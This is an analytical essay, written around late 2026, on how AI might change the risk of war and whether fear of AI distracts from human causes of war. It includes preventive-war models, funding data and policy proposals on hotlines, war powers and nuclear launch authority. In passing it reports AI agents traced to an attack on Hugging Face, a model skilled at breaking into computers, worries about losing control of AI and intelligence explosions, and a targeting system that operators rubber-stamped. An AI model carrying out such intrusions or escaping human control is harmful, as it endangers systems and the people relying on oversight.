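The RAND researchers think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises reduce the risk further.

These restraints work better against some of the pathways than others. An officer who checks a machine's output may catch an accident or a bad recommendation, but oversight won't stop leaders who have deliberately chosen to fight a preventive war. Mediators can bring A and B together to negotiate, but they can't make A's promise about next year believable. Nuclear deterrence does little for a country that has no nuclear weapons and no ally who would use them on its behalf. The conclusion also covers only major wars and direct triggers, so it doesn't rule out AI helping to cause smaller wars or being one of several causes of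 a large one.

### Hopes of a quick victory

A government can also attack because it thinks technology has made winning easy. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues that wars have often begun when an aggressor thought it knew how to win quickly, often with a technology it believed it had acquired first. He thinks AI may be particularly tempting because it can speed up both the fighting and attacks on the enemy's command systems. A leader might come to believe he could remove the opposing leadership before it could react.

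O'Hanlon gives many examples of disappointed hopes. Germany trusted its railways and industry in 1914. In 1941, after beating France quickly, Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and hoped in 2003 that precision weapons would make the war in Iraq easy. Vladimir Putin may have expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to go almost as smoothly as the seizure of Crimea had in 2014.

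Some of these cases are better evidence than others. Keir Lieber's research suggests that German leaders expected a long war in 1914. By O'Hanlon's own account, Putin's mistake came from an earlier success, not a new weapon. Like Lebow, O'Hanlon looks only at wars that happened. His cases are better evidence for overconfidence in technology among leaders already inclined to fight than for the claim that new weapons make war more likely.

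The 2026 campaign against Iran may belong on the list. John Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed yet again there, even with AI's help. Destroying many targets doesn't make an enemy government give in. Other leaders could take this as a warning, or they could decide that the software wasn't good enough yet and the next version will be.

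Beliefs about the losses a war would bring can be just as misleading. The essay *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries have too much faith in unmanned systems and underestimate how many people a major war would still require. If that is right, a president who expects to lose machines instead of soldiers is mistaken, but expecting few losses still narrows the bargaining range, however large the losses turn out to be.

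It is less clear that robots make the public more willing to support war. A RAND School dissertation, *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for military intervention. That is mildly reassuring, though Russian leaders don't depend much on public support when they decide to invade.

### The race for advanced AI

The largest shifts in power that people expect from AI would come from systems far more capable than those militaries use now. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence would do it far better than any person. Some writers think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world.

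Rendall and colleagues argue that a country in an AI race faces three dangers. It may lose the race, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of the systems they have built. They explain the danger of war partly through the security dilemma, in which one government's steps to protect itself frighten another into doing the same. Their worst case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that one country gains a decisive lead before its rivals can respond. For B in the example, that would be a jump to 0.8 or higher with very little warning.

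Public statements may add to the fear. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies make similar predictions in calmer language. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in people believing this. But an official in Beijing who reads these statements has some reason to raise his estimate of how much AI will strengthen America, and in the example B goes to war once that estimate is high enough.

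There are good reasons to doubt that he would recommend an attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike.

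Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, so AI may raise the value of the disputed territory as well as change who would win a war over it. In the example, B would not go to war over a rise in A's chance of winning to 0.6. But if the territory's later value doubled from 4 to 8, fighting now would be worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.1 = 4.4 to B, and waiting would be worth at most 1 + 0.4 × 8 − 0.1 = 4.1, so the same small shift in power would lead to war.

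It is debatable whether the United States and China are in an arms race. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre called their rivalry a competition to adopt AI, and said that AI made up only about 1% of the American defence budget. This is a fair objection to the idea that both militaries are spending heavily on AI weapons, but private companies pay for most American AI development, so the defence budget leaves out much of what a rival would fear. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, which is one reason they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

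Other scholars disagree about whether racing is dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster, while Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. One point in Kreps's favour is that years of uncertainty about who is ahead could also be dangerous. But a faster race also means larger jumps in power from one year to the next, and in the preventive-war example, large jumps leave A unable to offer enough to avoid war.

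### When a small war draws in a great power

Most work on AI and war is about the great powers attacking each other directly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think researchers have neglected smaller wars, which can also draw great powers in. Smaller wars are common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

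They describe three routes from a small war to a large one. Great powers may back opposite sides and end up fighting each other. A series of small wars may damage relations between great powers, as countries change patrons and disinformation spreads. And a small war may be a testing ground for military AI, which speeds up competition between the countries watching. For the first route, they multiply four quantities: how often small conflicts occur, how often great powers get involved, how often their involvement escalates, and how often nobody manages to de-escalate.

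Suppose, using invented numbers, that five small conflicts begin each year, great powers take opposite sides in 20% of them, 10% of those lead to a dangerous confrontation, and diplomats defuse 95% of the confrontations. The expected number of great-power wars is then 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. If diplomats defused only 90% of the confrontations, the risk would double to one war every 100 years. Because such a small decline matters so much, anything that makes crises harder to calm deserves attention, even if it starts no new conflicts.

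Kempkey and colleagues think AI could lead governments to choose war by changing the balance of power. They argue that the superpowers contained proxy wars during the Cold War because they had direct communication, hours to decide, a shared understanding of nuclear red lines, and some distance from the forces they backed. A government could deny responsibility for its proxy's actions or press the proxy to stop. Faster decisions and autonomous weapons would leave less time to do either and make denials less convincing. Fake videos and other disinformation could leave each side unsure of what had happened. Their examples of dangerous places include the South China Sea, the border between India and Pakistan, and Sudan, where six outside states are involved and Russian and American naval forces operate near one another.

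By their count, no proxy conflict became a great-power war during the Cold War, which they attribute to good and sometimes barely successful management rather than low risk. That count is debatable. In 1950, a war between North and South Korea drew in the United States and then China, and American and Chinese forces fought each other until 1953. If China was already a great power, this kind of escalation has already happened in the nuclear age without AI.

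Kempkey and colleagues judge whether a risk goes up or down, but not by how much. They don't estimate the risk of direct war between great powers, so they can't compare it with the risk of smaller wars spreading. They also allow that AI might help with crisis management. Their argument is a good reason to study smaller wars, but it isn't yet a reason to think that AI has made them much more likely to spread.

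### Why the balance may change slowly

All these arguments depend on AI greatly changing power, or at least beliefs about power, in a short time. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement, production and training before they make an army stronger. A better drone design, for example, doesn't help an army until factories have built the drones and soldiers have learned to use them.

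Slow change makes preventive war much less attractive. If A's chance of winning a war against B rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in three yearly steps of 0.1, and the years ahead were together always worth four times the current one, A could make large enough concessions each year that B would never gain by fighting instead, even though B would end up much weaker.

AI may also help both attackers and defenders. Burdette and six other RAND researchers studied several contests between the two in 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, they expect AI to make an enemy's forces easier to find by combining data from many sensors, but they think armies can respond with AI-assisted deception. They also expect AI to make networks more resilient against cyberattack in the long run, and they warn the United States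 against counting on an unassailable lead. Matan Chorev, who oversees RAND's work on emerging risks, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that the great powers will find it hard to turn an advantage in AI into dominance because they still depend on others for resources and markets.

Chorev, however, expects the gap between the great powers and emerging powers to grow, because no emerging power has the chips, money, talent and energy to build the most advanced AI. The danger could then shift to regional rivalries, where one country might fear a neighbour with access to American or Chinese systems. Nuclear weapons might not restrain either of them.

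### Nuclear weapons

Making war more destructive doesn't automatically prevent a preventive war. If each side lost 0.5 by fighting instead of 0.1, fighting now would be worth 2.0 to B. But B would also be worse off next year, because A could offer it 0.3, confident that B would accept. Waiting would give B at most 1.3, so B would still fight. The extra loss lowers both figures by the same amount.

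This changes once war becomes so destructive that B would rather lose the whole territory than fight over it. If a war did damage worth 2 to each side, fighting now would be worth 0.5 to B, while taking this year's benefit and then losing everything would be worth 1. B would choose peace whenever the damage to it exceeded 1.5, or 30% of the territory's total value. For almost any country, the damage from a nuclear war would far exceed 30% of the value of whatever it was fighting for.

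Deterrence of this kind depends on each side's second-strike force, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defences nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Edward Geist also expects deterrence to hold. Perry World House quotes him describing AI as a "fog of war machine", which would help a country hide its weapons and deceive anyone looking for them.

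Even an unfounded fear could be harmful. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, links the risks that countries take with AI to how quickly they believe the technology is advancing. He argues that a country is more likely to use AI in ways that could lead to escalation at machine speed if it lacks confidence in its second-strike force. If a government wrongly believed that a rival could soon find the government's submarines, it might therefore automate part of its response, creating the danger that supporters of the escalation view fear.

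### Could AI help governments agree?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that most of the new literature on AI and war is about risks and ethics, and much less is about bargaining. That literature neglects the possibility that AI could make agreements easier, for example by leaving governments with fewer secrets about their strength.

But better information about the future could also make war more likely. In the preventive-war example, if B thinks there is a 30% chance that A's AI will succeed, waiting is worth up to 2.54 to B, and B can keep the peace. If B's spies then prove that the AI works, waiting is worth at most 1.7, and B attacks.

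AI's good and bad effects may not cancel out, even if they are equally likely. The blog post *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers the possibility that AI is as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If the risk today were 0.5% a year, AI would either reduce it to 0.05% or raise it to 5%, for an average of about 2.5%, five times the present risk.

AI could do most to prevent this kind of war by making promises believable. The post mentions artificial judges that both sides trust, and Rendall and colleagues say that AGI might allow countries to make binding commitments. If such a judge could hold A to its promise of 1.5, B would have no reason to attack. But B would first have to be sure that A, which has the better AI, couldn't tamper with the judge.

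## Does the fear of AI-caused war draw attention away from human causes?

AI could help to cause a war through false intelligence, hasty automated replies or a sudden shift in power, so the risk is worth studying. But a researcher who spends a year on AI can't spend that year on border disputes. To test whether fear of AI draws attention away from human causes, researchers would have to ask where the attention and money would otherwise have gone.

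### What the claim requires

Fear of AI-caused war distracts from the human causes of war only if attention or money is limited and the fear takes some of it away from work on those causes. This makes war more likely only if the lost work was also better at preventing war than the AI work that replaced it.

Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on mediating border disputes. Its donors, worried about AI, give another $2 million, and the foundation then spends $3 million on AI and $9 million on mediation. Mediation has lost $1 million because of the fear of AI, so the distraction claim is true in this case. But the change makes war more likely only if a dollar spent on AI does less than a third as much to prevent war as a dollar spent on mediation. If the donors had given nothing extra, mediation would have lost $3 million, and a dollar spent on AI would have had to do at least as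 much to prevent war as a dollar spent on mediation to make up for the loss.

It can also be hard to tell whether a grant pays for work on AI or on the human causes of war. A study of how a chatbot might mislead a president is about both AI and misperception, one of Blattman's five causes of war.

### Grants, headlines and killer robots

The AI Frontiers commentator claims that the fear of AI-caused war draws research money and public debate away from human causes. He says Payne's wargame is one of scores of similar projects funded by millions of dollars in grants, and names ten funders, including the US defence and energy departments, Anthropic and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. He adds that the wider field of existential risk from AI, which studies how AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, has received billions. The subject has also reached the United Nations,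 the US Congress and summits between the United States and China.

This is good evidence that AI and nuclear war get attention, but not that people would otherwise have given more attention to something else. The commentator gives no figures for work on human causes, before or after the interest in AI began. Some of the funders he names also pay for a lot of nuclear work unrelated to AI.

In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Kevin Baker (2026) argues that the focus on AI displaced the more important questions of who had authorised the war and whether the strike on Minab was a war crime. Within days of the strike, he writes, the press was mainly asking whether Claude had picked the school. The New Yorker asked whether Claude could be trusted to obey orders in combat, and members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary about the use of AI in the strikes. Baker also objects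 to the phrase "AI error", because it makes the deaths sound like something a better algorithm could have prevented and gives the people who made the decisions "a place to hide".

Baker's explanation comes from Morgan Ames, who studies why people put such faith in certain technologies. As Ames explains in *Charismatic Technology*, the sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" to mean the authority leaders have when followers believe in their extraordinary powers. Ames applies the word to objects that fascinate people because of what they promise to do. Her main example is One Laptop per Child, a project to transform education in poorer countries with a cheap computer. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, said he couldn't think of a better way to eliminate poverty, create peace and work on the environment.

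One Laptop per Child's "hundred-dollar laptop" never cost less than $188, and the project sold about 2.5 million of them after hoping to sell hundreds of millions. Journalists kept mentioning a hand crank for charging it, though no working prototype ever had one. Ames concludes that charisma can survive contrary evidence and makes social change look simpler than it is.

Baker extends the idea from admirers to critics, arguing that someone who fears a chatbot can give it as much attention as someone who loves it. That is plausible, but Ames based her theory on archives, interviews and fieldwork about a technology that people hoped would do good. She did not measure whether the laptop took attention from other ways of improving schools, so her work suggests how a distraction could happen but does not show that one did.

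Lucy Suchman objects to the Terminator image, but not to all fear of autonomous weapons. In an introduction to an interview with her, The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) reports that she considers today's weapons early prototypes and expects more and more of them to fight without human control. She belongs to a committee that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons. In an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, she also urged Americans to challenge claims that an AI arms race is inevitable and to spend their taxes on diplomacy instead. She wants to move money away from building military AI, so hope for the technology would be the main distraction here, and fear of it might even help her case.

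### What the press covered after Minab

Baker did not count articles, and at least one early column does not fit his account. Eight days after the strike, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) called the argument about AI a "secondary debate" that had followed the uproar over the deaths. The columnist, Will Bunch, had written about AI targeting in Gaza two years earlier and thought the subject important, but he still called it "something of a red herring". He blamed President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, and said that Congress had not consented to the war. Like Baker's examples, one column can't represent the whole press, but it shows that a writer can be interested in Claude and still ask who started the war.

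The letter from Congress is also ambiguous, because it was about AI but went to Hegseth, the official responsible for the forces that carried out the strike. Baker's own essay, which is about military bureaucracy, gained readers from the interest he criticises. Longreads (2026) opened its recommendation of the essay with the question of whether Claude had chosen the school.

A test for distraction would have to count articles as well as compare shares. Suppose that without any interest in AI, newspapers would have printed 100 articles about the strike, 40 of which discussed who authorised the war. Interest in Claude then leads to 50 more articles, five of which discuss authorisation. The share discussing authorisation falls from 40% to 30%, which looks like distraction, but the number rises from 40 to 45. Interest in Claude would have displaced coverage of authorisation only if that number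 had fallen below 40.

Researchers could use similar cases to estimate what coverage of Minab would have appeared without Claude. They could compare it with coverage of the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, when no chatbot was under suspicion, by counting how many articles in the month after each strike discussed its legality or the commanders' decisions. The two wars differed in many ways, so several such comparisons would be better than one.

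### An experiment on distraction

Critics have similarly claimed that fear of an AI doomsday draws attention away from AI's more familiar harms. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. A reply, *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial's complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

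In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that version of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

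Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. The last column is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of questions the researchers tested.

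| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
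| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After adjustment for multiple testing, that result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The adjustment is sensible because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the 5% level would produce about three false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

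The larger third experiment did not find the same fall. Its result for impact and the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This is fairly good evidence against a large distraction effect of this kind, but it can't rule out a small one.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false, and argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. The first experiment's result fits that idea, since reading about catastrophe also made people think AI more capable of ordinary harm. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

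The experiments are only an indirect test of the claim about war. They compared worries about AI with other worries about AI, and reading about AI might strengthen all of these while weakening interest in, say, the border between India and Pakistan. Participants could also give every harm the highest rating, whereas an editor with limited space or a foundation with a limited budget has to choose. Participants answered after reading five headlines, so their answers are weak evidence about the effects of years of films and news stories.

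The researchers asked how important people considered other social issues, which would be closer to the claim about war, but they give no result for that question in the main text of their article. Researchers could test the claim directly by showing one group stories about AI starting a nuclear war and another group unrelated stories, then asking everyone to divide $100 between mediation, arms control, military AI safety and other causes.

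Fear of AI catastrophe may also hold less of the public's attention than the distraction claim assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of human extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. They say people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. Their work is about extinction in general, so a story about one country's missiles might affect people differently.

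### Where the money went

Foundations give little to prevent war, so a new cause could easily take money from an old one. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* cites figures from Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, which track such grants. Peace and security received 1.2% of nearly $33 billion in foundation giving, or about $390 million, and work on nuclear weapons received only part of that.

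| Year | Grants for nuclear issues, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

Funding fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021. Most of the fall came before the surge of interest in AI that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which suggests that AI did not take the money. The timing isn't conclusive, since people feared AI before ChatGPT, and in 2017 Musk had already warned about a third world war.

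The nuclear field's biggest loss was funding from the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation supplied nearly 60% of one year's nuclear grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger*. It decided to stop at the end of 2020, as its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* records, and then spent about $30 million helping the field adjust. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, the foundation explained that it could not see a way to reach its goals in the time it had set.

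Those goals included an international agreement, by 2030, on the material used in nuclear weapons. An outside evaluation, summarised by the MacArthur Foundation, found that grantees had made some progress but that international arrangements for controlling nuclear weapons were much weaker in 2020 than in 2015. The evaluators partly blamed weaker American leadership, tension between countries and the Trump administration's reluctance to involve outside groups. The summary does not mention AI. If the evaluators were right, a funder that was trying to reduce the human causes of conflict left partly because of those causes.

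The size of the field's funding loss depends on whether new funders are counted. Giving What We Can, in *Longview Philanthropy*, says the departure halved nuclear funding. Toma (2022) estimated a gap of only about $5 million a year after allowing for newcomers such as Longview Philanthropy. Longview also funds work on AI risk, so in this case a funder worried about AI was adding to nuclear funding as an older funder left.

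Causes compete for donors. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Environmental Groups Cut Programs as Funding Shifts to Climate Change* describes how the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, ended its long-running programme on nuclear safety and cleanup as donors turned to the climate. The AI Frontiers commentator fears a similar pattern, with AI in place of climate change. Interest can also fade without a competing cause. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, compare nuclear funding to the cycle of panic and neglect in pandemic preparation, which they attribute to people overestimating vivid threats and discounting slow ones.

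More recent grants are better evidence for the distraction claim. In 2025, a group of foundations led by the Carnegie Corporation pledged $10.2 million for nuclear work, with particular interest in AI and space, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The corporation also gave seven organisations $300,000 to $500,000 each to study how new technologies affect nuclear risk, according to its announcement, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* gives particular attention to AI, alongside arms control and competition between the nuclear powers.

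Longview reports that the group's first round of grants drew nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the more than $68 million in promising proposals. When funders turn down so much promising work, a grant to study AI probably leaves another project without money.

Even so, the foundations might have offered less without their interest in AI, like the donors who gave an extra $2 million. Some AI grants may also pay for older work under a new name. A team that wants to improve hotlines between capitals could mention AI in its application because it knows what funders want. To find out, someone would have to read both the rejected and the successful applications, and ask the foundations how much they would have given if there had been no AI projects to fund.

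Private grants are also a small part of what the world spends on avoiding war. Governments pay for embassies, mediators and peacekeepers, and a foundation's choices are almost no evidence about those budgets.

### The opposite charge

Insisting on human causes can be a distraction too. If every inquiry concludes that people were to blame, perhaps nobody will ask whether the equipment made their mistakes more likely or more deadly. Fitzgerald (2025) argues in *Death by Data* that official talk of accountability relies on "illusions of human oversight" for systems that work faster than anyone can think. On this view, an officer who approves a target in a few seconds is useful to the people who built the system because they can always blame the officer.

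Baker's account avoids this mistake, because he blames the people who built the fast targeting process as well as those who neglected the database. He cites a 2005 study in which John Fyfe, an American air force officer, examined the work of an operations centre during the invasion of Iraq. British officers led some shifts under stricter rules and took longer to reconsider the risks of each strike. Fyfe found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant unintended damage on those shifts. The British may have handled easier targets, so the comparison doesn't prove that going slowly saved lives. But it suggests that it is worth investigating how much time a system leaves people to reconsider, which an inquiry that stopped at "human error" would miss.

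The same emphasis could delay rules on weapons. A diplomat might argue that a treaty on autonomous drones is pointless until two rivals settle the dispute that makes them want the drones. If the dispute lasts thirty years, the treaty has to wait that long, although a limit on the drones might have made those years safer.

This charge needs the same kind of evidence as the distraction claim. Fitzgerald analyses how people justify military technology, but doesn't measure how many design faults or treaties they neglected as a result. Baker's article is some evidence that a writer can blame people and still examine the machinery closely.

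### What leaders talked about

The distraction claim might be most serious at summits, because presidents' time is scarcer than foundations' money. The AI Frontiers commentator says Biden and Xi found it easy to agree in 2024 on human control of nuclear launches because neither would have considered giving it up. If he is right, the agreement probably took little time away from other subjects.

Fear of AI may also have helped with a human cause of war, misunderstanding between rivals. It gave Biden and Xi a reason to discuss who can order a nuclear launch, which involves discussing each other's intentions and procedures. The danger is that leaders will sign an easy promise about machines, tell the public they have made nuclear war less likely, and put off a harder conversation about Taiwan or the size of their arsenals. Agendas and notes from the summit preparations could show whether officials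 dropped anything to make room for AI.

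## What would keeping the focus on human decisions require?

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen and then joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace'*. AI did not push nuclear weapons off the agenda, at least at that summit. But discussing the right subjects doesn't prevent a war unless it changes what leaders believe, what they can do alone, or how long they have to think.

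The AI Frontiers commentator wants governments to reduce the incentives for arms racing, for example by improving defences, and to teach political and military leaders what AI can really do. He also wants them to regulate hypersonic weapons instead of pursuing "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. So even the commentator who states the human-causes view most fully recommends restricting a technology.

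### Diplomacy and hotlines

Treaties with inspections address commitment problems, because a government can more easily trust a rival's promise if it can check that the rival is keeping it. According to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, the Shenzhen declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no deadline or format. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February. It had covered Russia's Avangard glider, which American inspectors saw in 2019, so the kind of arms control the commentator prefers now covers fewer weapons than it did.

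A hotline addresses misperception by letting one government explain an event before the other decides it was an attack. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline only helps if the other government answers, and when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined an American request for a call.

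In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, alongside regular talks on AI. An earlier attempt, at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, went badly. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for limits as a trap. The newspaper attributes the revival of the idea to shared alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, which would mean that fear of AI again gave the two rivals a reason to talk.

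Two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

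A government can't use a hotline to warn its rival about something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a hotline would have gone unused during that time. The rival also has to believe the warning. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the hotline to call it an accident. An honest government could prove its story with computer logs, but those might also reveal how its best systems work.

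### Checks on leaders

Blattman's first cause of war is leaders who ignore costs that fall on other people. Addressing it requires domestic checks on those leaders. In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. A 1973 law also requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to stop using them there after 60 days unless Congress agrees, with up to 30 more days to withdraw.

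Uncrewed weapons could weaken the War Powers Resolution. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past the law's 60-day deadline, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. By that reasoning, a president could wage a long drone war without the deadline ever applying. Congress could close the gap by counting attacks with uncrewed weapons as hostilities, but only people paying attention to the technology would think to write this check on leaders.

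Legislatures can also choose war. The House of Commons voted for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, relying on intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. A vote forces a leader to persuade others, but it offers little protection when they share the leader's mistaken beliefs.

### Authority over nuclear launch

According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at their 2024 meeting the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise. The statement covers only the decision, so both governments could still let AI interpret satellite warnings or draft the options a leader chooses from. It also doesn't provide for inspections.

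Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle, somebody has to do something, such as turn a key, rather than just let a machine proceed. The section also says that AI should not compromise how officers confirm that an order is genuine.

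These texts keep the decision with a person but do not improve that person's judgment. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him.

Some members of Congress have proposed forbidding a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. This rule would not delay a response to incoming missiles, which is the usual objection to such checks. Someone who believes that wars come from human decisions has good reason to care more about this proposal than about a promise about AI, since a reckless president is dangerous with or without AI.

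Trump and Xi seem to have agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in more than nuclear weapons decisions. Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This rests on Bessent's account, and the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked for details (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

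His wording would do little to prevent a flash war, because one could begin with a warning shot and a reply, neither of which is a major operation. "Involved" is also weak, because it covers an officer who approves a strike in two seconds.

### Time to check a warning

Giving leaders more time to decide can reduce the risk of pre-emptive war. A government can gain time by building forces that would survive a first strike, giving up plans to launch on warning, or negotiating limits on weapons that arrive with little notice, such as hypersonic gliders.

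Extra time to decide is useful only if officers have a way to check a warning. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to share data from their missile-warning systems, and in 2000 they planned a joint centre in Moscow staffed by officers from both countries, but it never opened. A Russian officer there who saw a suspicious satellite reading might have been able to ask the American beside him about it, although he would have had to decide whether to believe the answer.

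AI could make warnings harder to check even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a country's satellites and radars each wrongly show an attack on 1% of days. If their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly show one on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose that one AI program interprets both sets of data, and on 0.1% of days wrongly finds an attack in both. The program errs only a tenth as often as either instrument, but about every two and a half years the country will now get a false alarm that two sources seem to confirm. A simple remedy is to let people see the radar data before the program interprets it.

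### Why a human in the loop can fail

A person who approves each attack may have too little time to judge it. *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* (Jaura, 2026) describes an operator who faces hundreds of recommendations and has only a few seconds for each.

More time would not help an operator who has no independent information. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a report in the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If such a system wrongly marks 100 of 1,000 people, an operator who sees only the data that produced those errors may find almost none of them.

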